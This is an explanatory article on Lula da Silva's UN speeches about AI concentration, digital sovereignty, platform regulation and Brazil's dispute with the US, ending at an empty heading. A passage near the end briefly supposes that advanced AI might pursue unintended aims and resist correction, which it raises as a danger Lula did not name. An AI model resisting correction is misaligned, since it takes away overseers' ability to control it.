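# Lula da Silva's UN General Assembly speeches on AI, digital platforms and multilateral governance

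## The speeches and how technology entered them

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was president of Brazil from 2003 to 2010 and has been again since January 2023. Each September from 2023 to 2026, he gave the first national speech at the General Debate, the week in which heads of state and government address the United Nations General Assembly. He spent most of these speeches on war, hunger, climate change and UN reform. From 2024 on, he also argued that control of AI is becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries, and that governments should set the rules for AI through the UN, with every state taking part. He also argued that states have the right to regulate digital platforms, which are online services, such as social networks and delivery apps, that connect users and set the terms on which they deal with each other.

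The background to the speeches includes the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement on international cooperation that UN member states adopted at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, deals with digital technology and AI.

### The General Debate

In the General Debate, each member state can give a speech. Speakers seldom answer one another, and no vote follows. Brazil speaks first among the states, after the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Assembly. Terra's *Confira o discurso de Lula na ONU na íntegra* (2026) dates this custom to 1955. The usual explanation is that Brazilian diplomats volunteered in the UN's early years, when nobody else wanted to begin. The United States, as host country, normally speaks second, so in 2025 and 2026 Lula spoke just before Donald Trump, which made it easy for the press to compare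 them.

A speech at the UN General Assembly binds no other country and carries less weight than the Assembly's resolutions, which are themselves mostly recommendations. In rare cases, a speech can bind the speaker's own country. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, relying partly on a statement the French foreign minister made at the General Assembly. The court looks for a clear intention to take on a legal duty, and Lula's remarks on AI would not meet that test because they are appeals and statements of policy. They can still put a position on the record for other governments to take up and Brazil's diplomats to cite.

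Lula speaks in Portuguese, which is not one of the UN's six official languages, so most of the hall hears an interpreter. The Brazilian Presidency publishes official texts, which are safer to quote than transcripts of the interpretation. For example, the transcription company Rev rendered the Global Digital Compact as the "global digital contact" in its transcript of the 2025 speech.

Lula has help writing his speeches. In *As digitais de um diplomata e de um marqueteiro*, published in the magazine Veja, Pereira (2026) saw signs of work by a diplomat and a marketing strategist in the 2026 text. In his account, the speech mixed long-standing foreign ministry positions with messages for voters, and its drafters had short social media clips in mind. A line about technology companies may therefore be Brazilian policy, campaign material or both. A demand that Lula repeats when no presidential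 election is near is more likely to be policy.

### The 2023 speech

Lula's speech on 19 September 2023 was his first appearance on the global stage since regaining the presidency after more than a decade out of power, The Brasilians reported in *Lula Puts Climate and Inequality at the Center of His Speech*. He had narrowly beaten the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, in October 2022, and in January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters had stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Lula told the Assembly that democracy had allowed Brazil to overcome "hate, misinformation and oppression".

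Lula da Silva (2023), in *Speech by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva*, focused on inequality and never mentioned artificial intelligence. He listed the pandemic, the climate crisis, food and energy insecurity and the spread of racism, and said the word "inequality" could sum up these challenges. He said inequality was either at their root or made them worse.

He backed this with figures. Hunger affected 735 million people. The ten richest billionaires owned more than the poorest 40% of humanity, and the richest tenth of the world's population caused almost half of all carbon emissions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had made $160 billion in special drawing rights available to European countries and only $34 billion to African ones. Special drawing rights are a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency. Lula saw the IMF figures as evidence that international institutions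 reproduce inequality as well as failing to cure it. He asked for developing countries to have more say in the IMF and the World Bank, and for a more representative Security Council.

Lula mentioned digital technology in four sentences, without citing any figures. Early on, he said that racism, intolerance and xenophobia had spread, "encouraged by new technologies created supposedly to bring us closer together". He turned to inequality straight afterwards, so in his account technology helps to spread a hostility that has deeper economic causes.

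This order of causes matters for policy because regulating what online services carry could do a great deal if those services were the main source of intolerance. If inequality is the main source, such regulation treats a symptom, and most of the cure lies in measures Lula spent far more time on: taxing the rich in proportion to their wealth, making room for the poor in public budgets, and paying income support to families. He gave no evidence of how much technology contributes, and his wording ("at the root", or an aggravating factor) is loose enough that his claim would be hard to disprove.

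The remaining three sentences came later, at the end of an argument about the economy. Lula said that governments had not corrected the excesses of deregulation, and that unemployment and precarious work were wearing down people's confidence in the future, especially among the young. He said neoliberalism, the programme of free markets and a small state, had left behind a mass of excluded people, and "far-right adventurers" now offered them easy but wrong solutions. He argued for an active state in response. He called for inclusion policies in culture, education and digital life to support democracy. He defended press freedom and declared a fight against misinformation and cybercrime. He ended the passage by saying, "Apps and platforms should not abolish the labour laws we fought so hard for."

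In this argument, platforms are employers in all but name, and they add to the insecure work that leaves people open to extremists. They are also channels of communication that help extremists reach those people. Lula did not spell out this connection, but it explains why a passage on democracy includes a sentence on couriers and drivers.

The line on misinformation is the less developed of the two. In the 2023 speech, Lula placed it directly after a defence of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who was then in a British prison fighting extradition to the United States for publishing secret documents. Lula said nobody should be punished for informing society "in a transparent and legitimate way". He was clearly distinguishing between informing the public and misleading it, but he did not say who should decide which is which, a question that critics of platform regulation press hardest.

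The line on labour law concerns a more concrete dispute over who counts as an employee. Employment law in most countries protects employees with minimum wages, paid leave and contributions to social insurance. Delivery and ride-hailing companies generally treat their couriers and drivers as self-employed, so most of these rules do not cover them. The argument for Lula's view is that the companies exercise an employer's control without an employer's duties, because they set the price, assign the jobs and can cut a worker off. The companies reply that workers choose their own hours and can work for competitors, and that many value this freedom. The answer depends largely on whether control over price and access to work matters more than control over working hours.

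In March 2024, Lula's government sent Congress a bill that would have given ride-hailing drivers a minimum hourly rate and social security coverage while classing them as self-employed. This differed from the plain meaning of his earlier sentence at the UN, which suggested that existing labour law should apply.

Lula and US President Joe Biden took up the theme within a day of the speech, launching the Partnership for Workers' Rights in New York on 20 September 2023 with the head of the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work. Its aims included ending forced labour and child labour, tackling discrimination, and a digital transition that serves workers, which would cover work through apps. The partnership was a statement of shared intent and placed no obligation on any platform company. It shows that in 2023 Lula could present the effect of technology on workers as common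 ground with Washington, which was no longer the case by 2025.

Technology was still a side issue in the 2023 speech, and the Brazilian government treated it as one. The government's summary, *At the UN General Assembly, Brazil’s Lula calls for global union* (2023), quotes the sentence on new technologies and racism but leaves out apps, labour law, misinformation and cybercrime. It also lists the three priorities, none of them digital, for Brazil's coming presidency of the G20 (the group of major economies): hunger, poverty and inequality; the energy transition and sustainable development; and reform of international governance.

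Lula left AI out of his 2023 speech because he had other priorities, not because it was too early to raise it. ChatGPT had been public for almost ten months, and Biden, speaking directly after him, told the Assembly that AI held both great potential and great danger. Lula did complain that the sovereign equality of nations was eroding, and that negotiations in which every country has a voice and a vote had lost momentum. A year later, he used both complaints as premises in his argument about AI.

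### How much he said about AI

In the official texts, Lula devoted no sentences to AI in 2023, six in 2024 and one in 2025. The counting method matters because the numbers are small. His sentences are short, and the 2024 count includes two fragments that depend on the sentence before them. All six are about AI, but only three contain the words "Artificial Intelligence".

*Speech by President Lula* (Lula da Silva, 2024) devotes six sentences to AI, about 100 words in English and roughly a twentieth of the speech. In them Lula described an "oligopoly of knowledge" and asked for AI governance in which all states have a seat. Recent events favoured the subject. UN members had adopted the Pact for the Future, with its digital annex, two days earlier, and Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked Elon Musk's social network X for defying its orders. Even so, the coverage did not lead with AI. The Brasilians'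 *UN General Assembly* opened with Lula's complaint that world leaders were going round in circles and his criticism of the Pact's "difficult approval" and "limited scope".

*Discurso do presidente Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva* (Lula da Silva, 2025) reduced the discussion of AI to one sentence, which committed Brazil to building multilateral governance of AI in line with the Global Digital Compact. Other leaders were still interested in the subject, and CEBRI (2025), a Brazilian think tank on international relations, listed AI among the central themes of that year's General Debate, along with climate change, nuclear deterrence, and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

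Events in Brazil offer a better explanation. That month the Supreme Court had sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for trying to stay in power after losing the 2022 election. The Trump administration had imposed tariffs on Brazil and sanctions on Brazilian officials in support of Bolsonaro, as La Nación's *"Fuerzas antidemocráticas intentan subyugar las instituciones", dice Lula en la ONU* reported. Lula spent much of his time defending Brazilian democracy and its courts. In the passage on technology, he focused on the right to regulate platforms, where he disagreed most directly with Washington, then discussed new Brazilian legislation on children's online safety, digital markets and data centres, and ended with the sentence on AI.

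The number of sentences Lula gave to AI measures his attention to it but is a poor guide to how firm his position was. In 2024 he made a general demand for a kind of governance that did not yet exist, while in 2025 he used a single sentence to tie Brazil to a named agreement that UN members had already adopted. That sentence is arguably more useful to a diplomat than the 2024 demand, even though it explains less of why AI needs governing.

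The count covers only 2023 to 2025, but Lula also spoke about AI in 2026. Xinhua's *Lula advierte de crisis de credibilidad de ONU y pide multilateralismo* (2026) reported that he called for regulation of AI and the big technology companies, and warned against technology that develops without rules, transparency or ethical limits. The headline of Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) included his remark that "techno-oligarchs" want neoliberalism without rules. The remark links the technology companies to neoliberalism, which he had blamed in 2023 for leaving people behind.

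Lula's main subject changed between 2023 and 2026. He closed his 2023 speech by saying that inequality should inspire outrage. Near the start of his speech on 22 September 2026, he said he was moved by indignation at a UN that was failing to prevent war and a Security Council that did not do its job, according to the text in Globalist's *Lula all’Onu* (2026). He asked governments to choose between multilateralism and unilateralism, democracy and extremism, and sovereignty and subordination.

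Lula was by then seeking re-election, with the first round of voting less than two weeks away. His opponents included Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. In a Datafolha poll reported by Terra, 46% of voters ruled out voting for Lula, and the same share ruled out Bolsonaro. Relations with the United States had also worsened again. Holanda and Strickland (2026), in *Na ONU, Lula defende soberania e manda outros recados a Trump*, described a speech of about 20 minutes in which Lula warned against foreign interference in elections and declared that Brazil did not belong in anyone's backyard. Pizarro (2026), in *Lula x Trump*, observed that the backyard line was aimed at Trump but also served Lula's campaign, and listed AI regulation among the subjects on which the two presidents disagreed. The demand for AI rules owed less to the campaign, since Lula had already made it in 2024, two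 years before the election.

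## The argument that AI power is too concentrated

Lula made this argument briefly at the General Assembly in 2024 and more fully at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. His main concern in both speeches was who controls the technology.

### The 2024 passage

In *Speech by President Lula at the opening*, Lula da Silva (2024) told the Assembly that growing asymmetries in AI were leading to "a true oligopoly of knowledge". An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers, who can keep prices high and choose their customers. The Portuguese text, *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU* (United Nations, 2024), uses the word *saber*, which covers know-how as well as facts. Lula may have meant that few companies know how to build advanced AI. This is only partly true, since researchers publish many of their methods and carry others to new employers. He may also have meant that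 people increasingly learn about the world through a few companies' systems, which would fit his concern with culture and information later in the passage.

He then said that "unprecedented concentration" was growing in the hands of a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries. Concentration among people, companies and countries poses three different problems. Some founders hold enough votes to overrule all other shareholders, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Competition law can help when a few companies dominate a market, but it does much less about concentration by country, because twenty rival AI companies in California would all still be under the US government's authority.

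"Unprecedented" is the hardest word to defend, because Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners and IBM dominated computing in the 1960s. AI may be new in the range of work that a single company's product can affect.

Lula instead wanted an "emancipatory" AI, but he did not define the word. At the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, he had asked for AI rules that would strengthen "cultural and linguistic diversity" and develop "the digital economy of our countries", according to The Brazilian Report (2024). This suggests that he wanted developing countries to build their own AI industries as well as buy from abroad. The BRICS group of emerging economies later made the idea more specific. Its members declared that each country should be able to set its own rules, build research capacity, protect data and gain technological autonomy, according to BRICS Brasil, the website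 of Brazil's 2025 presidency of the group.

He also wanted AI that "reflects the Global South" (in Portuguese, has its "face"), meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Language models learn largely from online text, much of it in English, and tend to do worse in languages with little text online. They handle Portuguese fairly well but not Brazil's many indigenous languages. To improve this, developers would have to collect more text and speech from speakers of those languages. That could conflict with Lula's next demand, for AI that protects personal data, unless those communities agree to the collection and have a say in how developers use the data.

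In the same sentence, Lula asked for respect for human rights and for "information integrity", a UN term for information that people can rely on as accurate. Few governments would object to either in principle, and he did not say how to enforce them.

Lula said AI should "above all" be a tool for peace. This demand does not follow from his complaint about concentration, because if more countries could build advanced AI, more armies could use it too. Limits on military AI would need a separate agreement, and Brazil has supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

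### The New Delhi speech

Lula returned to the subject on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. English versions of the speech vary slightly in wording.

In New Delhi, Lula explained how those who hold power over AI came to have it, whereas in 2024 he had mostly described who they were. According to IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026), he said that algorithms are more than mathematical code and form "part of a complex power structure". He named computing capacity, infrastructure and capital as the crucial elements, and warned that without collective action AI would deepen historical inequalities.

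According to *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026), Lula also said that a "handful of conglomerates" was appropriating the data of citizens, companies and public bodies, while the countries that produced the data got no equivalent value or income in return. The Government of Brazil's news page *Mission to India* (2026) put his best-known line in a headline, "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination".

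Lula described a loop in which companies collect data from people around the world and use their capital and computing power to turn it into products. They sell these products back to the countries the data came from and spend the profits on more computing power. A country without such companies supplies data and pays for the results, while others keep the gains and make the decisions.

Lula also argued that large technology companies' business models rely on exploiting personal data and on sensationalist content that feeds radicalisation, according to New Kerala's *Lula Calls for UN-Led AI Governance to Prevent Tech Domination*. Video Highlight's automated outline of the speech, *Lula participa de sessão plenária de cúpula sobre impacto da Inteligência Artificial*, lists two groups the technology does not reach: the 2.6 billion people who have no internet connection and the 660 million who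 will still lack electricity in 2030.

The data is probably the weakest link in this loop. One person's data is worth little alone, and users receive free services in exchange, so an "equivalent return" is hard to define. Developers also train language models largely on public text and code, and increasingly on text that other models have written. If Brazil withheld its data, the leading developers would lose some knowledge of Brazil but could continue their work, which they could not do without chips.

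### Testing the argument

Lula's argument has four premises:

- A few companies in a few countries control the means of building advanced AI.
- This concentration will last.
- It harms countries that have no AI industry.
- Markets will not correct it.

He concluded that governments must act together, and he wants them to do so through the UN.

The evidence for concentration is strong. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with the research group Epoch AI, covers 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, as governments and universities fell behind. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the US lead is too large for this to change the conclusion.

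AI investment and model development are also concentrated. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. American organisations produced 40 notable models that year, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. The investment figures exclude state funding, so they understate China's investment. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40% of the world's business spending on research and development. That figure covers every industry, so it is weaker evidence of concentration in AI.

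AI power seems more likely to stay concentrated among a few countries than among a few companies. The leading companies compete hard, and several Chinese developers have joined them since 2023, but China is the only country that could come close to American resources. Entry is also getting more expensive. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers was doubling every year, and estimated that the largest one in March 2025, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had cost $7 billion. Governments may be reinforcing the divide. Dias reported that India had signed Pax Silica, a US-led pact of 12 countries to secure the AI supply chain, and that Brazil was not part of the talks.

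The claim of harm is harder to test, because a country can benefit greatly from technology it does not make, as most countries do from airliners. Brazilians who use foreign AI presumably find it worth having. The harm lies mainly in dependence, because a supplier, or the supplier's government, can change the terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Brazil, while exempting 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Brazil lost nothing, but for four months its future access to chips depended on a decision it had no part in. US tariffs and sanctions that summer gave Brazilians further reason to take this risk seriously.

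India is a partial counterexample. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit*, an analysis from a Brazilian digital rights organisation, reported that the Indian conglomerate Reliance had promised to invest $109.8 billion in AI and data infrastructure over seven years, and that the Adani Group had promised $100 billion for data centres by 2035. Private money can therefore build AI infrastructure in the Global South, and local companies can own it. But few developing countries have such a large market or such rich conglomerates, so smaller countries are more likely to get foreign-owned data centres, or none.

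### The objection from open-weight models

The best reason to doubt Lula's argument is the existence of open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Alibaba and other Chinese companies have released many other open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

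A Brazilian university or ministry can download such a model, adapt it to Portuguese or to Brazilian law, and run it on its own machines without sending data abroad. The developer cannot switch it off or raise its price. If this is possible, "oligopoly of knowledge" is a poor description, since some of the field's most valuable knowledge is free. How well a country uses AI then matters most. Many people at the New Delhi summit held similar views. Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South* noted that discussions there centred on how countries can deploy AI, while recent debates elsewhere had focused on breakthroughs in the most advanced models.

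Lula's supporters can reply that downloading a model doesn't give anyone control over the chips and data centres needed to serve it to millions of people. IHU (2024), the publication of a Brazilian university institute, made a similar point months before the UN speech, describing today's AI as infrastructure with thousands of servers. Downloading a model also gives no control over the next one, which the company can keep closed. Developers rarely release the data and code that others would need to build the model themselves.

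Relying on Chinese models also replaces one foreign supplier with another. Brookings' *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation* cites this as a reason for Washington to help, arguing that a pragmatic American approach could advance Brazil's AI sovereignty and reduce Chinese influence in the region.

The objection refutes the claim that countries like Brazil have no access to advanced AI. A delay of a few months hardly matters to a school or a tax office, though it matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model. The reply supports a narrower version of Lula's argument, that most countries can use AI but depend on others for chips and future models. That dependence is a reason for a government to invest in computing capacity and keep several suppliers, but it gives less support to the word "domination".

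### Brazil's own conduct

Brazil's government has tried to reduce this dependence with a national AI plan, which Lula presented in New Delhi as a way to improve public services and create jobs. The plan has a budget of about R$23 billion (around $4 billion) for 2024–2028, more than half of it in loans. State-owned companies supply only R$0.43 billion, according to *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, a set of slides from the science ministry (MCTI). A working group of ministries, development banks and research agencies monitors the plan and must report on it every year.

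The whole budget is smaller than the estimated hardware cost of one xAI supercomputer, so Brazil cannot expect to compete with the leading developers. But the money can pay for researchers, public computing capacity and adapting existing models to Brazilian needs, which is a modest form of the autonomy Lula asked for.

His policy on data centres has drawn more criticism. In September 2025 the government issued tax breaks for companies that build them in Brazil, which it expected to cost R$7.5 billion in revenue, about a third of the AI plan's budget. It used a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Martins (2025), in *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil’s Efforts to Regulate Tech*, argued that Lula "slips" on this subject. In his UN speech that month, Lula praised "sustainable data centers" but did not mention the tax breaks.

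In return, developers must reserve 10% of each data centre's capacity for the Brazilian market, but can sell the rest abroad. They must also invest the equivalent of 2% of their equipment spending in Brazil's digital industry, use only renewable energy, and meet limits on water and power use.

The Brazilian government says more than 60% of the country's data is processed abroad because hosting it at home costs too much. Fernando Haddad, then finance minister, called this a problem of "data sovereignty" that needed immediate attention. Brazil can also promote its renewable energy as an advantage. Lula told the UN in 2024 that 90% of the country's electricity came from renewable sources.

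Martins replied that the companies that could benefit are all foreign, so the same corporations would process the data on Brazilian soil. Sérgio Amadeu, a professor at the Federal University of ABC, told her that technology companies encourage people to confuse the location of data with sovereignty over it. Companies can operate a data centre remotely, and under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American courts can order US companies to hand over data they store abroad. Three Brazilian civil society groups called the policy a "serious inconsistency" in a government that had championed sovereignty. They also warned of water shortages, higher energy costs and conflicts over land. In the state of Ceará, an indigenous group was going to court over a planned $10 billion TikTok data centre, saying nobody had consulted them. Lula met TikTok's chief executive the day before his UN speech.

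Whether the tax breaks help Brazil depends largely on what would happen without them. If the data would otherwise stay on servers abroad, Brazil gains some legal and physical control over the machines, along with construction work and a little research money. If the companies would have come anyway for the cheap, clean electricity, Brazil is giving up revenue for nothing. Either way, it gains no control over chips or models, which Lula treats as the source of power. When he spoke in New Delhi five months later, Congress was still discussing how to attract data centres.

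On the day of that speech, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and presented the data-centre plan. According to a 2025 study that Dias cited, Brazil had spent more than $200 million in public money on Google products in three and a half years. These purchases do not in themselves make Lula's criticism of dominant companies hypocritical, since the lack of alternatives is part of his complaint. But each contract makes it harder to switch suppliers, so a government that believes his argument would want terms that make switching easier.

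### The dangers he names and omits

In New Delhi, Lula warned about AI but also said it could improve medicine, public services, and food and energy security. People already face most of the dangers he named. ANBA, a Brazilian news agency, reported that he cited hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide. New Kerala reported that he also cited autonomous weapons, the exploitation of workers and false content that distorts elections. IANS reported that he raised the risks to girls and women with Pichai and told him about proposed measures to protect Brazil's creative industries.

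Loss of human control over advanced AI is a separate danger, in which a system might pursue aims that nobody intended and resist correction. Lula did not mention it in the 2024 passage, and none of these accounts of the New Delhi speech includes it. He came closest in New Delhi when he called putting human beings at the "centre of our decisions" an urgent task, as reported in Millennium Post's *Putting humans at centre of our decisions an urgent task*. That remark is about priorities and does not address whether people could stop a system that had escaped their control. His warning at the UN in September 2026 about technology without rules or ethical limits is broad enough to cover loss of control but does not name it.

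His government knew of the issue, as Brazil was among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control" in the most advanced systems. Lula's emphasis may reflect a suspicion, common among campaigners in the Global South, that talk of AI safety draws attention away from other harms. Data Privacy Brasil described these campaigners' worry that governments treat harm from AI as accidental or technical when it is structural, and that safety institutes and technical standards are pushing rights aside.

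The omission leaves a gap in Lula's argument, because concentrated power and loss of control can call for opposite remedies. Spreading the ability to build advanced AI would weaken the oligopoly, but it would also give regulators more developers to watch. But loss of control could harm every country, including those with no say in how the leading companies build their systems. Lula could have used this to strengthen his case that those countries deserve a say.

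## The argument that states may regulate digital platforms

Lula's case for regulating digital platforms rests mainly on sovereignty, because Brazil's courts can order a social network to obey Brazilian law, while the country can do little by itself about who controls AI chips. In 2024 he told the Assembly that a state should not be intimidated by people, companies or platforms that think themselves above the law. He said sovereignty includes the right to make laws, judge disputes and enforce rules within a country's territory, including online. This is often called digital sovereignty, which covers the digital services, data and infrastructure used in that territory.

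He named no company, but X was blocked in Brazil as he spoke.

### The suspension of X

The dispute began in April 2024, when Elon Musk said X would restore accounts that Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered it to block. Many of the accounts belonged to supporters of Jair Bolsonaro. Moraes opened an inquiry into Musk, and X accumulated fines for disobeying orders. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. On 28 August Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new one. It did not, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil.

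Moraes based the suspension on X's refusal to obey court orders, its unpaid fines and its lack of a legal representative, which Brazilian law requires of foreign companies operating in the country. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, upheld the suspension unanimously on 2 September. X then blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid R$28.6 million (about $5 million) in fines, and Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October.

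The case for the suspension is strong even if some of the original orders were wrong. Few governments would let a company with more than 20 million users in their country ignore the courts. A company that thinks an order is unlawful can appeal, but X also disobeyed the orders.

The ban is harder to defend as proportionate. It cut off millions of people who had broken no law, and Moraes threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Luiz Fux, one of the five judges, voted for the ban but objected to fining users indiscriminately. Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, to cover X's fines, although Starlink belongs to a separate company with other shareholders.

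Lula claimed this power only within Brazil's territory, so his principle supports blocking an account for users in Brazil but not removing it for everyone else. The video platform Rumble and Trump's media company tested that limit in February 2025, when they asked a court in Florida to declare that Moraes's orders had no force in the United States. The judge found that nobody had served the orders through the proper treaty channels, so the companies did not have to obey them there.

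### The 2025 passage

Lula returned to the subject a year later with a fuller argument in *Discurso do presidente Lula na abertura do Debate Geral* (Lula da Silva, 2025). He began with children, saying that one measure of a democracy is its ability to protect families and childhood. This was a shrewd choice because child protection has support well beyond the Brazilian left.

Lula said platforms could bring people together in ways nobody had imagined, but that people had used them to sow "intolerance, misogyny, xenophobia and disinformation". His wording leaves open how much of the blame lies with users and how much with the companies. Police and courts can pursue users, but if the companies' own systems promote hostile posts because those posts hold attention, the law has to regulate how platforms work.

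He then said that the internet could not be a "lawless land", and that regulation means treating what is already illegal offline as illegal online. The principle is attractive because it requires no new criminal offences. Brazilian law already punishes racism, fraud and threats, both online and offline.

Lula's principle that the law should treat online conduct as it treats offline conduct covers less than he suggested. Brazil has no general offence of spreading falsehoods, although electoral law punishes some knowingly false statements about parties and candidates. In 2021 Congress voted to make mass deception during elections an offence, but Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, and Congress upheld the veto in May 2024. Much of the disinformation Lula complained of is therefore legal offline, so under his principle it should be legal online too.

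The principle also leaves open who should be liable. If someone makes a threat by phone, the law punishes the caller, not the phone company. A newspaper, however, is liable for what it prints. A social network does not write its users' posts, but it ranks and recommends them and sells advertising beside them, so it falls somewhere between the two.

Lula also said that regulation does not restrict freedom of expression. This is true if he meant that applying existing law adds no new limits on what people may say, but liability can still restrict speech. A platform earns almost nothing from a single post and may have to pay damages for it, so the cheapest response to a complaint is to delete the post, even if it is probably legal. The person who wrote it has more reason to defend it, but the platform decides whether it stays up.

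Finally, Lula said attacks on regulation cover up shady interests and shelter crimes such as fraud, human trafficking, paedophilia and assaults on democracy. Some evidence supports the claim about interests. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. A company in that position has a financial reason to resist stricter rules. But the accusation does not address objections from critics without such an interest, such as civil liberties groups, and it encourages officials to treat opposition to a bill as a sign of guilt.

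### New duties for platforms

Lula praised Brazil's Congress for acting quickly on children's safety. In August 2025 a video by the Brazilian YouTuber Felca, about people who sexualise children online for profit, drew tens of millions of views. Both houses passed a child-protection bill within weeks, and Lula signed it on 17 September, six days before his speech. The law took effect in March 2026.

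The law applies to any digital service that children are likely to use. Social networks must link the accounts of users under 16 to a parent or guardian. Services with pornography or other material unsuitable for minors must check ages by a reliable method and cannot rely on users declaring that they are adults. Companies may not profile children to target advertising, and games for children may not sell loot boxes, which are paid prizes with random contents. Platforms must remove material that sexually exploits children once a victim, parent or authority notifies them, without waiting for a court order. Fines can reach R$50 million per violation.

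Most of these duties concern the design of services, so they raise fewer free-speech problems than orders to remove political posts. But age checks may require adults to give a company a document or a face scan before they can read lawful material.

The digital-markets bill, which Lula sent to Congress that same week, has even less to do with speech. It would create a unit inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to supervise companies with annual revenue above R$5 billion in Brazil or R$50 billion worldwide. Cade could choose which of these companies need special rules and set different rules for each. It could, for example, require a company to let users take their data to a competitor, or stop an app store from favouring its owner's apps. Competition authorities normally have to prove an abuse after it has happened, which can take years in a fast-moving market. The bill would let Cade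 set rules in advance, but those rules could burden conduct that turns out to be harmless.

Congress had not legislated on the harder question of what users post. A broad bill on platforms passed the Senate in 2020 but stalled in the lower house in 2023, after heavy lobbying by technology companies and opposition from conservatives. The Supreme Court then changed the rules.

Under Brazil's internet law of 2014, the *Marco Civil da Internet*, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the court ruled, by eight votes to three, that this protected people's rights too little. The new rules depend on the content:

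- For most illegal content, a platform can be liable if it ignores a notice from the person affected.
- For defamation and similar offences, a court order is still necessary.
- For paid or boosted posts, and for networks of bots, the court presumes that the platform is liable, unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time.
- For the gravest content, including terrorism, incitement to suicide, child sexual abuse and attacks on democracy, the platform must act without waiting for a notice. It is liable if its systems fail as a whole, but one missed post is not enough.

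Keeping the court-order requirement for defamation protects a good deal of political speech, because politicians often use defamation claims against their critics. The category of attacks on democracy is riskier for such speech, because harsh criticism of the electoral court can be hard to tell from incitement. Other cases, such as a call to storm a government building, are easy to recognise.

The ruling also complicates Lula's appeal to sovereignty, which gives Brazil the right to make these rules but does not settle which branch of government should make them. The court said its rules would apply until Congress passed new legislation. The ruling's defenders say the court had to decide cases about a law it found inadequate. Critics say judges wrote detailed policy that elected legislators had failed to agree on.

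### The American complaint

On 9 July 2025 Trump wrote to Lula announcing a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He demanded an end to Bolsonaro's trial and accused Brazil's Supreme Court of sending American platforms hundreds of secret, unlawful censorship orders. He also complained of a trade deficit with Brazil, although the United States had a surplus. The tariff took effect on 6 August, with exemptions for aircraft, orange juice and hundreds of other products.

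Washington revoked visas for Moraes and other judges. On 30 July the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Moraes under the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets people the US accuses of corruption or serious human rights abuses. The Treasury accused him of censorship, arbitrary detention and politicised prosecutions. It sanctioned his wife in September, the day before Lula spoke at the UN. Araujo (2025), in *Lula tells UN that attacks on Brazilian judiciary unacceptable*, called Lula's speech a "thinly veiled response" to US foreign policy. The Brazilian Report noted that Trump used his own speech that day to attack Brazil's policies on online content moderation.

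The American case is also commercial. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. It argued that Brazil may be punishing American companies for refusing to censor political speech, and that liability for users' posts raises their costs. American companies also expect to be the main targets of the digital-markets bill. Its thresholds depend on revenue, not nationality, so it could also apply to China's ByteDance or Latin America's Mercado Libre, but most of the largest platforms are American.

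The complaint about speech deserves an answer, particularly where Brazilian orders affect people living in the United States. But the tariffs were a poor remedy because they fell on coffee growers and manufacturers who had no influence over Moraes. A foreign government's demand to stop a criminal trial also made Lula's argument about sovereignty much easier to accept.

Much of this pressure has since eased. In November 2025 Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from most of the tariff, and in December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Moraes and his wife. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The Section 301 investigation rested on a different law, so the ruling did not end it. In September 2026 Lula told the UN that Brazil had achieved record exports despite the tariffs, according to Terra's *Veja como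 foi o discurso de Lula na Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2026).

### Enforcing the law or suppressing speech

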